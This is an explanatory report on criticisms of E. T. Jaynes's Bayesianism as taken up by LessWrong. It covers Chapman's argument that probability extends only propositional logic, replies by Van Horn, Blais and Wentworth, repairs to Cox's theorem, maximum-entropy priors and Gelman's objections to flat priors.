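# Criticisms of E. T. Jaynes's Bayesianism in and around the rationalist community

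## What did Jaynes claim, and what did LessWrong take from him?

Bayesianism is the view that a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 is reporting a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly they believe a statement given what they know, and they should revise it as evidence comes in. Frequentists apply probability only to repeatable experiments, so they define the probability of heads as the share of heads a coin would show over an endless run of tosses. The American physicist Edwin T. Jaynes, who died in 1998, took the Bayesian view further than most Bayesians. He argued that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for all reasoning under uncertainty, whether about a burglary or a coin toss. This report calls that position Jaynesian Bayesianism.

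The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the discussion site LessWrong in 2009. The site and the "rationalist" community that grew up around it took Jaynes's theory as their model of good thinking. The objections come from David Chapman, a former AI researcher who writes about how people think, statisticians such as Andrew Gelman, and members of the community such as Richard Ngo. Most of these critics use Bayesian methods or approve of them, but they dispute how broadly Jaynes's claim applies.

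### The robot and its rules

Jaynes began lecturing on probability in 1956, and his notes grew into a book that he never finished. His editor, G. Larry Bretthorst, chose to publish it without the missing chapters as *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (Jaynes 2003). A draft had been online since at least 1998.

That draft of *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1996) begins with a policeman on a dark street who hears an alarm, sees a jeweller's broken window, and watches a masked man climb out with a bag of jewellery. He concludes at once that the man is a thief. This doesn't follow deductively, since the man could be the owner, on his way home from a costume party without his key, rescuing his stock after a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. Jaynes wanted to know why the conclusion still seems almost as secure as a proof.

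He thought that the study of real human brains would bog the question down, so he imagined designing a robot instead. It reasons about statements that are definitely true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" qualifies; a verdict on which of them wrote the better music does not. Jaynes imposed three requirements on the robot:

1. It represents the plausibility of each statement by a real number.
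2. Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. If news makes A more plausible, for instance, and leaves the plausibility of B given A where it was, then "A and B" must not become less plausible.
3. It is consistent. Every valid route to a conclusion gives the same number, the robot ignores no relevant evidence, and it assigns the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same.

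The last part of the third requirement sets Jaynes apart from Bayesians who treat credences as personal opinion. In a review of *Probability Theory*, Baierlein (2004) placed him in the "objective degree-of-belief" school.

With the help of Cox's theorem, a result of the physicist Richard Cox whose assumptions are themselves in dispute, Jaynes derived two rules from these requirements. Write P(A | C) for the credence in A given background information C. The product rule is

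P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C)

and the sum rule is

P(A | C) + P(not-A | C) = 1.

Bayes' rule takes one more step. "A and B" is the same statement as "B and A", so the product rule also holds with the letters swapped, and the two versions must be equal:

P(A | C) × P(B | A and C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B and C).

Dividing both sides by P(B | C) gives

P(A | B and C) = P(A | C) × P(B | A and C) / P(B | C).

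Let A be a hypothesis and B a piece of evidence. Then P(A | C) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence, and the left-hand side is the posterior, the credence afterwards. Since P(B | A and C) cannot exceed 1, evidence can raise a credence a great deal only if P(B | C) is small, meaning the evidence was very unexpected. This explains the policeman's confidence, because innocent men hardly ever climb out of jewellers' windows in masks. Jaynes remarks that if they did so every night, policemen would soon learn to ignore it. He also showed that as credences approach 0 and 1, the rules turn into ordinary deduction, which is why he called probability theory "extended logic".

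Yudkowsky's introduction for beginners has a worked case. Yudkowsky, in *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, supposes that 1% of forty-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of those without. One woman gets a positive result. Her probability of having cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103, or about 7.8%.

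The denominator adds the probabilities of a true positive and a false positive. For example, of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 also test positive. So only 80 of the about 1,030 women who test positive have cancer.

According to the studies that Yudkowsky cites, only about 15% of doctors get this right, and most answer between 70% and 80%. They replace the prior with the test's detection rate. When researchers stated the problem in numbers of women, 46% got it right. The answer depends on all three inputs. If the false-positive rate were also 80%, a positive result would leave the woman's probability of cancer at 1%, so the test would be worthless. If only one healthy woman in a million tested positive, a positive result would raise that probability to 99.988%.

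Jaynes called these rules "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference", and meant inference of any kind, but he also set limits. He wrote that nobody needs probability theory where deduction can settle a question. Bayesian methods can start only when a problem has a model, a set of hypotheses and priors. Many scientific problems go through an exploratory phase without these, and some never leave it. For that phase he recommended maximum entropy, a rule for assigning probabilities from sparse information, which itself needs a list of possible outcomes. He also denied that he was describing how people think. People judge whether a statement is welcome, important or funny while they judge how plausible it is, and he did not assert that plausibility in a human mind has a unique numerical measure. But he thought that a rational person who noticed himself breaking one of the requirements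 would want to change his thinking. This makes the robot a standard for people, though Jaynes gave little guidance on how to meet it.

### The book as LessWrong's standard

Yudkowsky supplied much of that guidance. Before he read Jaynes, he had regarded Bayes' rule as a neat tool with many uses. He recalls in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) that he found probability theory set out in Jaynes's book as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". On this view, a reasoner may have to approximate the rules because exact calculation takes too much computation, but will then do less well than the optimum, even if the approximation is unavoidable. This is strong Bayesianism, the view that Bayesian reasoning is the ideal against which all real reasoners, however limited, should be judged. It goes beyond the mathematics in one respect, because Yudkowsky was applying Jaynes's result to reasoners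 with limited computing power, while Jaynes derived it for a robot that has no trouble computing.

Yudkowsky also admired Jaynes himself. In *The Level Above Mine*, he recalls that a friend who borrowed Jaynes's book told him Jaynes was like "a thousand-year-old vampire", and that he knew exactly what the friend meant. He wrote that he aspired to master his own subject as Jaynes had mastered probability. His essay *Probability is in the Mind* presents an idea he took from Jaynes, that probabilities describe a state of partial information, not a property of the coin or the patient.

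When LessWrong members set up a reading group in 2010, *Less Wrong Book Club and Study Group* named Jaynes's book as the first text. Morendil (2010), in *Book Club Update and Chapter 1*, counted 57 people from at least 11 countries who planned to take part. Refsgaard and dentalperson (2023), in *E.T. Jaynes Probability Theory*, still called the book "one of the foundational texts for Rationalists", but judged that its real audience was graduate students in physics. If they are right, many rationalists probably know Jaynes mainly through Yudkowsky.

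Members also wrote the theory into the site's vocabulary. The old LessWrong Wiki jokingly defined "Bayesian" as the "secret technical codeword" that cognitive scientists use for "rational". It also called Bayesian probability theory, apparently in earnest, "the math of epistemic rationality" (forming true beliefs) and Bayesian decision theory the math of instrumental rationality (achieving goals). The same wording was on LessWrong in 2026. Another LessWrong page gives a far more modest definition, in which the core claim of every kind of Bayesianism is that probabilities are subjective degrees of belief.

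### Weaker and stronger claims

The gap between those two definitions is wide, and Chapman has drawn up a useful scale for measuring it. In a chapter of a book in progress on his site Meaningness, he lists six claims that someone might make for "probabilistic rationality", by which he means probability theory together with decision theory and statistics. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. It is extremely valuable in some situations, and people should use it there.
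2. It is the complete and correct theory of induction, the drawing of general conclusions from particular cases.
3. It is the complete and correct theory of uncertainty.
4. It is the complete and correct theory of epistemology, the study of knowledge.
5. It is the complete and correct theory of rationality.
6. It applies everywhere, and people should use it always.

Chapman accepts the first and rejects the rest. Against the last two, he points out that programmers write software to a specification and physicists solve differential equations mostly without probabilities, and both activities are surely rational. Against the fourth, he objects that probability theory needs every belief to be flatly true or false, and doesn't help with vague words, what is relevant, or where new ideas come from. He thinks the third fails because the theory covers only uncertainties that someone has already identified.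 The second comes closest to convincing him, since statistics often gives good advice on how far to trust a scientific theory, but he notes that scientists managed for centuries without it. Defenders often reply that no other general theory of induction is better. Chapman answers that there may be no general theory to find, and that different sciences have different methods, each fairly reliable when used well.

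Jaynes's position matches the third claim. He remarked that deduction needs no help from probability, so he does not make the sixth claim, and the examples of software and differential equations are much weaker as a result. The wiki's two definitions, one for true belief and one for successful action, amount to the fourth and fifth claims. The modest definition, that probabilities are degrees of belief, is not on the scale, because a person can hold it and still accept only the first claim.

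### The exchange of 2013

Chapman had first written about the subject in 2013, in a Meaningness post on what he called "pop Bayesianism". He was responding to a video in which Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, explained how Bayes' rule had changed her thinking. Chapman agreed "violently" that everyone should understand basic probability, and wanted high schools to teach it. But he objected that enthusiasts were preaching a single formula, which is hard to grasp by itself, obvious to anyone who knows the basics, and almost never usable in daily life. Without the formula, he argued, Galef's advice amounted to holding beliefs less firmly, and less firmly still when contrary evidence turns up, which he called "just common sense".

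He feared that the formula might do harm by making people overconfident "because they think Sacred Mathematics justifies them". He based this on his impression that the pop Bayesians he met often seemed sure of things he found very unlikely. That is thin evidence, and he did not press the charge hard, giving Bayesianism 2 out of 10 on his own tongue-in-cheek scale of dangerous ideas. The charge can be tested, because people who state their credences as numbers can check how often the things they call 80% likely come true. Nobody in the exchange produced such a record. One LessWrong reader, Vaniver, who liked to give friends an 80% chance of turning up to game night, admitted having too little data to tell whether the figure was accurate.

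The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that August in Slate Star Codex's *On first looking into Chapman’s “Pop Bayesianism”*. He argued that Bayesianism looks empty only because people who have absorbed it forget what the alternatives are like. He described two. "Aristotelians" think that a belief needs a proof, and tell atheists that they are really agnostics because they cannot prove there is no God. "Anton-Wilsonists", whom he named after the writer Robert Anton Wilson, conclude that because nothing is certain, it is best to believe nothing. A Bayesian can instead say there is a 60% chance that God does not exist, and move to 50% or 70% as evidence arrives.

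Alexander admitted that the Aristotelian sounded like a straw man, but he offered examples from his own life. In medical school, a fellow student wanted to commit a psychiatric patient against his will if there was any chance at all that the man would shoot himself, and the senior psychiatrist had to explain the basics of probability. Alexander granted that people handle uncertainty well enough in familiar situations, just as they speak without studying grammar, but he thought they need a theory for unfamiliar ones, such as politics, religion or philosophy.

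His stories show that intelligent people sometimes reason in black and white, but not how common the habit is or whether Bayesianism is the cure. His second type, named after Wilson, also doesn't describe Wilson well, as a commenter showed by quoting him in favour of a scale of probabilities from 0 to 10.

Chapman replied in the comments under Alexander's post that Bayesianism was "extremely limited as an account of effective and accurate thought", though not wrong. He wrote that whenever he pointed out how seldom anyone can do the calculation, people told him that Bayesianism really meant respecting evidence and being reasonable. He argued that a useful debate needed a position between "always apply Bayes' Rule" and "don't be an idiot". He thought avoiding Alexander's two errors was too close to "don't be an idiot", and was compatible with many other approaches that Bayesians had no right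 to claim as their own.

Readers came closer to such a position than Alexander had. Vaniver listed habits that people can learn from the equation without calculating anything: attending to base rates, considering rival hypotheses, and asking how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than another. Ian Pollock, another commenter, applied the idea to the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror treats a boy's upbringing in the slums as evidence that he committed a murder there. Almost every other plausible suspect comes from the slums too, so the boy's upbringing doesn't single him out. The other jurors call the man a bigot but miss that he is reasoning badly. Pollock's point is more definite than "don't be an idiot", and it needs no numbers. Chapman called Vaniver's list "really great".

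Alexander and Chapman then each conceded some points. Alexander guessed that fewer than 1% of people had even heard of Bayes. Chapman agreed that probably no more than 1% could apply basic probability theory, and called this a disaster. Chapman defined epistemology as working out what is true or useful, and Alexander agreed that Bayes is only a small part of that, though an important one. But Alexander used the word to mean the theory of what knowledge is and whether anyone can have it, and he thought Bayes contributed much more to that. He added that "no one claims Bayes explains everything", which is hard to reconcile with the wiki's account of epistemic rationality.

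The quarrel was therefore partly about a word, but Alexander and Chapman also disagreed on substance. Alexander thought numbers were the obvious way to distinguish "pretty sure" from "really sure" whenever accuracy matters. Chapman thought they were "sometimes" a good way to handle uncertainty, but usually not. He also thought that most of the work of understanding something is choosing the terms in which to state the hypotheses, and that Bayes' rule doesn't help with that.

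Chapman said more than once in the thread that he had not yet written his actual critique, but his first post hints at where it would start. He went through the three tenets in Kaj Sotala's 2010 LessWrong article "What is Bayesianism?" and found two of them obvious. The third was that people can measure belief by probability and use the laws of probability to choose between beliefs, and that they must do so if they want their beliefs to be correct. Chapman accepted all of it except the word "must", and said the reason was technical.

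## Is probability theory an extension of logic?

Jaynes called probability theory "extended logic". In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on Meaningness, Chapman objects that it extends only propositional logic, the weakest part of logic. Propositional logic applies "and", "or" and "not" to whole statements without representing their internal structure. Predicate logic can also represent objects, their relations, and claims about "all" or "some" objects.

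The difference shows up in the textbook argument that all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, and therefore Socrates is mortal. Propositional logic represents the three statements as unrelated letters, a, b and c, and c doesn't follow from a and b. To see why the conclusion follows, a reasoner has to look inside the statements and notice that two of them mention Socrates and two mention men.

The sum and product rules also ignore the internal structure of statements. Chapman agrees that the rules extend propositional logic, and points out that George Boole and others knew this in the nineteenth century. But logicians usually mean predicate logic when they say "logic", and scientists need predicate logic to make any general claim about how things are related.

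### Snarks and fathers

Chapman's main example comes from Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, in which some snarks are dangerous creatures called boojums. Someone who works with probabilities might write

P(boojum | snark) = 0.4.

Strictly, only statements have probabilities, and "snark" is a category, so "P(boojum | snark) = 0.4" isn't probability theory. "P(Edward is a boojum | Edward is a snark) = 0.4" is legitimate, but it covers only Edward. The general version works because readers assume that both words refer to the same creature. Without that assumption, someone who learned that Carlotta is a snark could conclude that Edward has a 0.4 chance of being a boojum. Keeping track of what each term refers to gets harder when a claim involves several things, such as a person, a cave and a monster near the person.

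Predicate logic does the bookkeeping explicitly:

for all x: P(boojum(x) | snark(x)) = 0.4.

The repeated x guarantees that the snark and the boojum are the same creature, and anyone may put Edward in place of x. But the whole line is now a statement of predicate logic, so it is either true or false. A person who is unsure of it may want to give it a credence, and to revise that credence after finding that Edward is both a snark and a boojum:

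P(for all x: P(boojum(x) | snark(x)) = 0.4 | snark(Edward) and boojum(Edward)) = 0.8.

Chapman asks what this formula could mean. He asks what someone should expect of the next snark, what happens in the remaining 0.2 of probability, and whether the general claim is false if the true figure is 0.400001. The formula has a probability inside a "for all" inside another probability, and Chapman wrote that nobody yet had a general account of such mixtures. Researchers had worked out only restricted systems that don't allow them freely.

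Chapman's other test case involves reasoning from particular facts to a general rule. Suppose biologists believe that every vertebrate has exactly one father. They then sequence some DNA, which gives a 0.99 probability that Arthur is Edward's father, a 0.99 probability that Harold is, and only a 0.01 probability that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. This should lower their confidence in the general rule, but Chapman held that working out how is "outside the scope of probability theory".

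He argued that even with unlimited computing power, probability theory could not be used to reason about relationships, because it cannot represent them. Scientists get by because they supply the predicate logic informally, and then tend to credit probability theory with what the logic did.

Chapman traced the mistake to Jaynes. In the 1930s some logicians experimented with "non-Aristotelian" logics, which had truth values besides true and false. Chapman thinks that when critics told Jaynes his theory extended only a simple kind of logic, Jaynes took them to be recommending those systems, rightly dismissed the systems as irrelevant, and missed the point about "all" and "some". This is a guess about Jaynes's reasoning, and the objection doesn't depend on it.

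### The replies

Kevin Van Horn, who has published on Cox's theorem and defends Jaynes, granted the central point that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and wrote that he had thought it too obvious to mention. He added that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and had failed to identify which logic he was extending. For Van Horn, predicate logic is a tool for building models and working out their properties, and probability theory is then used to weigh those models. On this view Jaynes's mathematics stands, but his claim that probability theory extends logic holds only if "logic" means propositional logic.

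In November 2016, Brian Blais replied in *Probability Does Extend Logic* that he could find no specific problem in which logic reached a conclusion that probability could not, or in which probability gave a demonstrably wrong answer. Jaynes wrote every probability as conditional on background information *I*, and Blais argued that this information can include whatever a reader needs to interpret "snark" or "cave". For the example about fathers, he proposed using the DNA data to calculate and compare the probabilities of two models, one in which every vertebrate has exactly one father and another in which every vertebrate has one or two.

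Blais is right that probability theory can handle the case, and a short calculation shows this more clearly than he did. Arthur is a father of Edward, Harold is too, and they are different individuals. Each of these three statements has a 0.01 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.03. If all three are true, Edward has two fathers and the rule is false, so the credence in the rule can be at most 0.03. (Someone who began almost certain of the rule would have distrusted the laboratory and would never have reached 0.99 for both men.) But both this calculation and Blais's models depend on recognizing that two fathers for Edward contradict a statement about all vertebrates, and that step is predicate logic.

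A LessWrong commenter added that the gap Chapman had found also appears in purely propositional statements, which don't use "all" or "some". If someone learns C and revises their credence in A, the size of that change doesn't determine how much they should revise their credence in "A and B". They have to supply more probabilities before the rules give an answer.

John Wentworth made the most general reply, in comments on a 2024 LessWrong post by Ngo. He treats predicate logic as a compact way to describe a set of possible worlds. A reasoner adds enough probabilities to fix the weight of each world, and the probability of any sentence, including one with "all" in it, is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. Different logics with different probabilities are rival models, which the reasoner compares against data in the usual way. He thought Chapman understood everything except model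 comparison, and had noticed "a glaring model-comparison-shaped hole". Wentworth asked for a practical case in which anyone needs to do predicate logic on the probabilities themselves, and could think of none except self-reference. Another commenter answered that Chapman's real worry was how to reason about relationships when the concepts are vague. A better logic of "all" and "some" would not meet that separate objection.

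### Credences for sentences about everything

Wentworth's proposal is easy to carry out when the world contains few objects. Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) describes the standard translation. If there are exactly ten snarks and each has a name, "all snarks are boojums" means the same as "snark 1 is a boojum, and snark 2 is a boojum", and so on up to ten. This removes the word "all", so the ordinary rules apply.

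With infinitely many objects, the list never ends. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a condition for this case in 1964. His condition is that, if the ravens are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the credence in "all ravens are black" must equal the limit of the credence in "ravens 1 to n are all black" as n grows. This requires the language to have a name for every raven, since an unnamed white raven would not be on the list.

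Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extended this work to higher-order logic, which, unlike ordinary predicate logic, can generalise about properties and functions. They proved that some priors satisfy Gaifman's condition and also give positive credence to every sentence that can hold in worlds where named examples are enough to tell different properties apart. The restriction to such worlds is needed because no prior can satisfy Gaifman's condition and give positive credence to every consistent sentence.

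The reward is that a reasoner with such a prior can learn general laws. "All ravens are black" implies that the first n are black, so Bayes' rule gives

P(all are black | first n are black) = P(all are black) / P(first n are black).

Gaifman's condition implies that the denominator shrinks towards the numerator as n grows. Since the numerator is above zero, the ratio approaches 1. For example, someone might give "all ravens are black" a credence of 0.1 and think that, if it is false, each raven is black with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. Their credence that the first ten ravens are black is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.1009. After seeing ten black ravens, their credence that all ravens are black is 0.1/0.1009, or about 99%.

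Hutter and colleagues contrast this with a prior that ignores general sentences and treats each raven as an independent coin toss. A reasoner with that prior could see a million black ravens and still give the next one a 1/2 probability of being black, while remaining certain that a non-black raven exists somewhere. This supports part of Chapman's argument. Sensible-looking probabilities for individual facts don't by themselves produce sensible beliefs about "all", so a reasoner has to give general sentences some credence from the start.

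But Chapman's claim that probability theory and predicate logic could not be combined in general was too strong. Hutter and colleagues distinguish between probabilities assigned to a sentence and probabilities that appear inside it, and Chapman's last snark formula has one of each. Higher-order logic can express the inner kind, and Hutter and colleagues present their results as much of the foundation for a system that handles both.

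They could not offer a way to calculate the answers. Building their prior requires determining which sentences have a suitable model, and no algorithm can do that for every sentence. For this reason they described their sample reasoning agent as "fictitious", and they left the choice of approximations as an open problem. So the difficulty is nearly the reverse of the one Chapman described. A reasoner able to settle even questions no algorithm can settle could have coherent credences about relationships, but real reasoners can't compute them. Chapman could fairly answer that predicate logic, not probability, still represents the relationships. He also notes that predicate logic contains probability theory, since mathematicians can write the axioms of probability in predicate logic.

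### What Cox's theorem proves

People who call probability the only consistent extension of logic usually cite Cox's theorem. It starts from plausibilities, numbers that need not obey the rules of probability. Let x be the plausibility of A given C, and y the plausibility of B given A and C. Cox assumed that x and y determine the plausibility of "A and B" given C, so it equals F(x, y) for some function F.

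Now add a third statement, D, whose plausibility given A, B and C is z. A reasoner who wants the plausibility of all three together can combine A with B first and then bring in D, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Or they can combine B with D first, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Jaynes required every valid route to give the same number, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. Multiplication satisfies it, because (xy)z = x(yz). Addition does too, but adding the logarithms of probabilities is just multiplication on another scale. The key step in the theorem is showing that if F is continuous and increases with both inputs, every solution is multiplication on some scale. Rescaling the plausibilities then turns F into the product rule. A similar argument derives the sum rule from the assumption that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of not-A.

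Critics have challenged almost every assumption of Cox's theorem. Van Horn reports that Glenn Shafer rejects three of them: that a plausibility is a single real number, that the plausibility of A determines the plausibility of not-A, and that a function like F exists. Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem assumes every statement is either true or false.

The most damaging problem was that the associativity equation has to hold only for values of x, y and z that occur together. The equation forces F to be multiplication if those values fill the whole range from 0 to 1, but if only a few combinations occur, it does not constrain F anywhere else. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that most versions of the theorem do not cover even a roll of two fair dice. The dice have 36 possible outcomes, so every probability about them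 is a fraction with a denominator of 36 or less, and most values between 0 and 1 never occur.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed with a counterexample that one step in Jaynes's proof can hold only if a certain set is infinite. On a finite domain, a system can therefore meet the stated conditions without being equivalent to probability. This was awkward for Jaynes, who insisted on starting from finite sets.

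Terenin and Draper repaired the proof by assuming that if the rules apply to a situation, they also apply to two separate runs of it. Anyone who can reason about one roll of the dice must then be able to reason about further rolls, which supply the values that a single roll lacks. The assumption seems reasonable, and the repaired theorem covers infinite problems as well as finite ones like dice. But they still assume that plausibilities are real numbers and that something like F exists, so Shafer's objections remain.

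Van Horn dropped those assumptions and required only that plausibilities preserve four features of propositional logic. Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable. Neither defining a new symbol nor adding irrelevant information changes a statement's plausibility. If A implies B given what is known, but B does not imply A, then A is less plausible than B. From these requirements he proved that plausibilities must behave like probabilities, and that the probability of A given X is the share of the ways for X to be true in which A is also true. If someone knows only "A or B", there are three possibilities (both, only A, only B), and A is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3.

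This answers Shafer better than the other repair does, but it doesn't by itself allow learning from experience. Suppose the only information is that the first n ravens were black. Van Horn's rule counts one possibility in which the next raven is black and one in which it isn't, so the probability that it is black is 1/2 however large n is. This is the coin-tossing prior, under which past tosses don't change the prediction for the next one. Van Horn notes that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had explicitly rejected the same uniform distribution. For a reasoner to learn from experience, the premise must also state how the ravens are connected, and Van Horn leaves open whether all relevant background knowledge can be stated this way. His proof covers only finite problems and finite approximations of infinite ones.

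Chapman thinks all this is irrelevant, because the theorem applies only to propositional logic even when the proof works. He says that Cox was explicit about this and blames Jaynes for the wider reading. The repairs make the case for probability much stronger within propositional logic, but not beyond it.

### Two gambling boxes

Chapman had already tested the idea that one number is enough in a puzzle he posted on LessWrong. A player has a hundred one-dollar coins and draws a gambling box at random from a sack. For each coin the player puts in, the box returns either two dollars or nothing. A brown box pays out 45% of the time. Two green boxes look identical, but one pays out 90% of the time and the other never pays out. The player can see the colour of the box drawn.

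With either colour, the first coin has a 0.45 chance of winning $2, so its expected return is 90 cents. The player with the brown box should keep the money. The player with a green box should gamble, because a single payout proves that it is the good box, and every later coin is then worth $1.80 on average. Suppose the player bets each original coin at most once, tries one coin and stops if it loses. The expected final sum is

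0.45 × $180.20 + 0.55 × $99 = about $135.54.

Trying a second coin after one loss raises this to about $138.61. After two losses, the chance that the box is the good one is 1 in 101, so the player should stop. The same probability of 0.45 therefore goes with opposite decisions, and Chapman concluded that a single probability does not capture everything the player knows.

Many readers, including the mathematician John Baez, replied that ordinary probability theory handles the puzzle. The player has credences about many events, and some of these differ between the boxes. The chance that the first two coins both pay out is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, for the brown box and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41, for a green box. Cox assumes that each statement gets one number, and "the first coin pays out" is only one of the relevant statements.

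Chapman's own solution came from Jaynes, who called it the A_p distribution. It assigns a credence to each possible payout rate p. For the brown box, all the credence is on 0.45. For a green box, half is on 0 and half on 0.9. Both average 0.45, but a payout moves all the credence for the green box to 0.9 and leaves the brown box's unchanged. One commenter argued that this was more than a change of notation, because the A_p distribution compactly summarises the possible sequences of wins and losses, which soon become too numerous to list. Chapman said that fairly simple decision theory was enough for this puzzle, so it is a poor counterexample to Jaynes, though it does show that a probability of 45% is little help on its own in deciding what to do next.

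The same device resolves some of Chapman's questions about snarks. If the inner 0.4 is the rate at which snarks turn out to be boojums, the remaining 0.2 of credence is spread over other rates. A rate of 0.400001 then gives almost the same predictions as 0.4, and the probability that the next snark is a boojum is the average of all the rates, weighted by credence. Chapman still thought the A_p distribution could handle only the very simplest cases and was probably unworkable in practice even for those.

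### Rival ways of measuring uncertainty

Other systems drop the single number. Someone might say that a probability is between 0.3 and 0.8 but consider any more exact figure meaningless. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends a method of this kind for discussing the risks of AI. The method replaces one probability with two numbers, "belief" and "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance. If two of a die's six faces cannot be stars, the plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6, and the belief may be lower. When there is no ignorance, both numbers equal the ordinary probability.

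In Meaningness, Chapman judged that where probability theory fails, rival systems like these fail too and "just add complexity", even though he thinks that people often have no basis for an exact probability. He said that he had no expertise in the subject and had formed this view from casual reading, so it counts for less than his argument about logic. The Georgetown brief makes a case for using belief and plausibility but does not show that people have made better decisions with them.

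Chapman held much the same view in 2026. That June, he published an article in *Meta-rationality* that urged readers to ask whether another approach to uncertainty would serve them better than probability. One reader commented that choosing another formal system is almost always a mistake, because probability is all anyone needs to model uncertainty mathematically. Chapman liked the comment, but said he would rather call probability "all you can get".

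## Where do priors come from, and how is a wrong model found out?

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior, but someone has to supply the prior. Followers of the statistician Leonard Savage let each person supply their own. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, replied that this kind of probability belonged to psychology and had no place in applied statistics. His basic requirement for priors, as for his robot, was that the same information must give the same probabilities.

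To apply the requirement, a reasoner needs a way to turn information into numbers. Jaynes used only "testable" information, meaning information for which it is clear whether any proposed prior agrees with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is an example. He knew of no method that could use an untestable statement such as "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that the quantity might be greater than 100", even if Jones is a good judge of such things. When many priors agreed with the testable information, Jaynes chose the one with the greatest entropy.

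### The die that averages 4.5

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outcomes:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. Jaynes illustrated its use in 1962 with a problem that *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) examines in detail. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times, and the average was 4.5 spots, not the 3.5 expected of a fair die. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

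Many distributions average 4.5. One gives fours and fives a probability of 1/2 each, but a person who chose it would be claiming to know that the other four faces never come up. Its entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms, while the highest possible with an average of 4.5 is 1.61. The maximum-entropy distribution makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer, so the probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

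Jaynes called this the distribution that "assumes the least", and *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) defends the method on much the same ground. Jaynes also connected the distribution to frequencies by proving that, among long sequences of tosses that average 4.5, the overwhelming majority contain the six faces in nearly these proportions.

Critics objected that the average is data about past tosses, and that a Bayesian should update on data. Van Enk does the calculation. He starts with credence spread evenly over every possible set of chances for the six faces, then keeps only the sets that average 4.5. The results are close to Jaynes's:

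| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.262 | 0.342 |

The updated probabilities have large error bars (0.196 for a six), so van Enk thinks it rather futile to argue over which row is more reasonable. But the two methods also disagree about a die that averages 3.5. Maximum entropy gives every face 1/6, as for a fair die. Updating gives one and six a probability of 0.141 each, and three and four 0.193 each, because many loaded dice also average 3.5, and extra weight on a middle face barely changes the average.

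The error bars matter once someone bets on two tosses. Updating gives a probability of 0.342² + 0.196², or about 0.155, for two sixes in a row, because a first six is evidence that the die favours sixes. Squaring Jaynes's figure gives only 0.120. Jaynes admitted that his solution covered a single toss and could not supply the probability for a pair. The same gap appeared with the gambling boxes, and in both cases the remedy is to assign credences to the chances themselves.

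Van Enk credits Teddy Seidenfeld with a further objection, that maximum entropy could violate the basic requirement that people with the same information reach the same priors. If someone describes each toss of a die more fully, by including the side faces visible after it lands, maximum entropy gives different probabilities for the top face, although the extra detail seems irrelevant. Jaynes recognised a similar problem for continuous quantities, where the answer depends on whether the user works with, say, a length or its square. He added symmetry arguments to settle the choice, and thought they succeeded in many important problems, though not all.

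The statistician Persi Diaconis worried, more practically, that "automatic priors" can keep people from working out what they actually know. In *A Frequentist Does This, A Bayesian That* (2004), Diaconis recalls raising this with Jaynes, who agreed. Jaynes told him to build existing knowledge into the prior and "save max ent for filling in at the end".

### Flat priors and the 5-to-1 bet

Gelman is a Bayesian who works mostly on politics and other social science, where even that advice is hard to follow. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that social scientists rarely have a theory that meaningfully constrains how their variables are related, let alone the noise. They decline to look for a unique, objectively correct prior, calling the search "an enterprise with an uninspiring track record".

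Gelman prefers weakly informative priors, which he describes in *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics* (2009). They let the data largely determine the estimate but are strong enough to exclude absurd values, which can otherwise dominate it when data are sparse. A reader of his blog gave the example of estimating how many gallons of milk people have in their fridges. The number can't be negative and is seldom more than a couple, so a prior that falls quickly above zero is better than one under which a thousand gallons is plausible.

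Gelman (2019), in *What's wrong with Bayes*, explains why a flat prior, which favours no value over any other, is less modest than it looks. Suppose a study estimates the effect of a treatment as 1, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 1. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is one standard deviation below the centre, so 84% of the curve lies above zero. The analyst should therefore be willing to bet at about 5 to 1 that the effect is positive.

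But if the treatment did nothing, about 32% of such studies would produce an estimate at least this far from zero in either direction. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), Gelman had already called such a result "exactly what one might expect from chance alone". He thinks that anyone who regularly offers 5 to 1 odds on evidence like this will soon go bankrupt.

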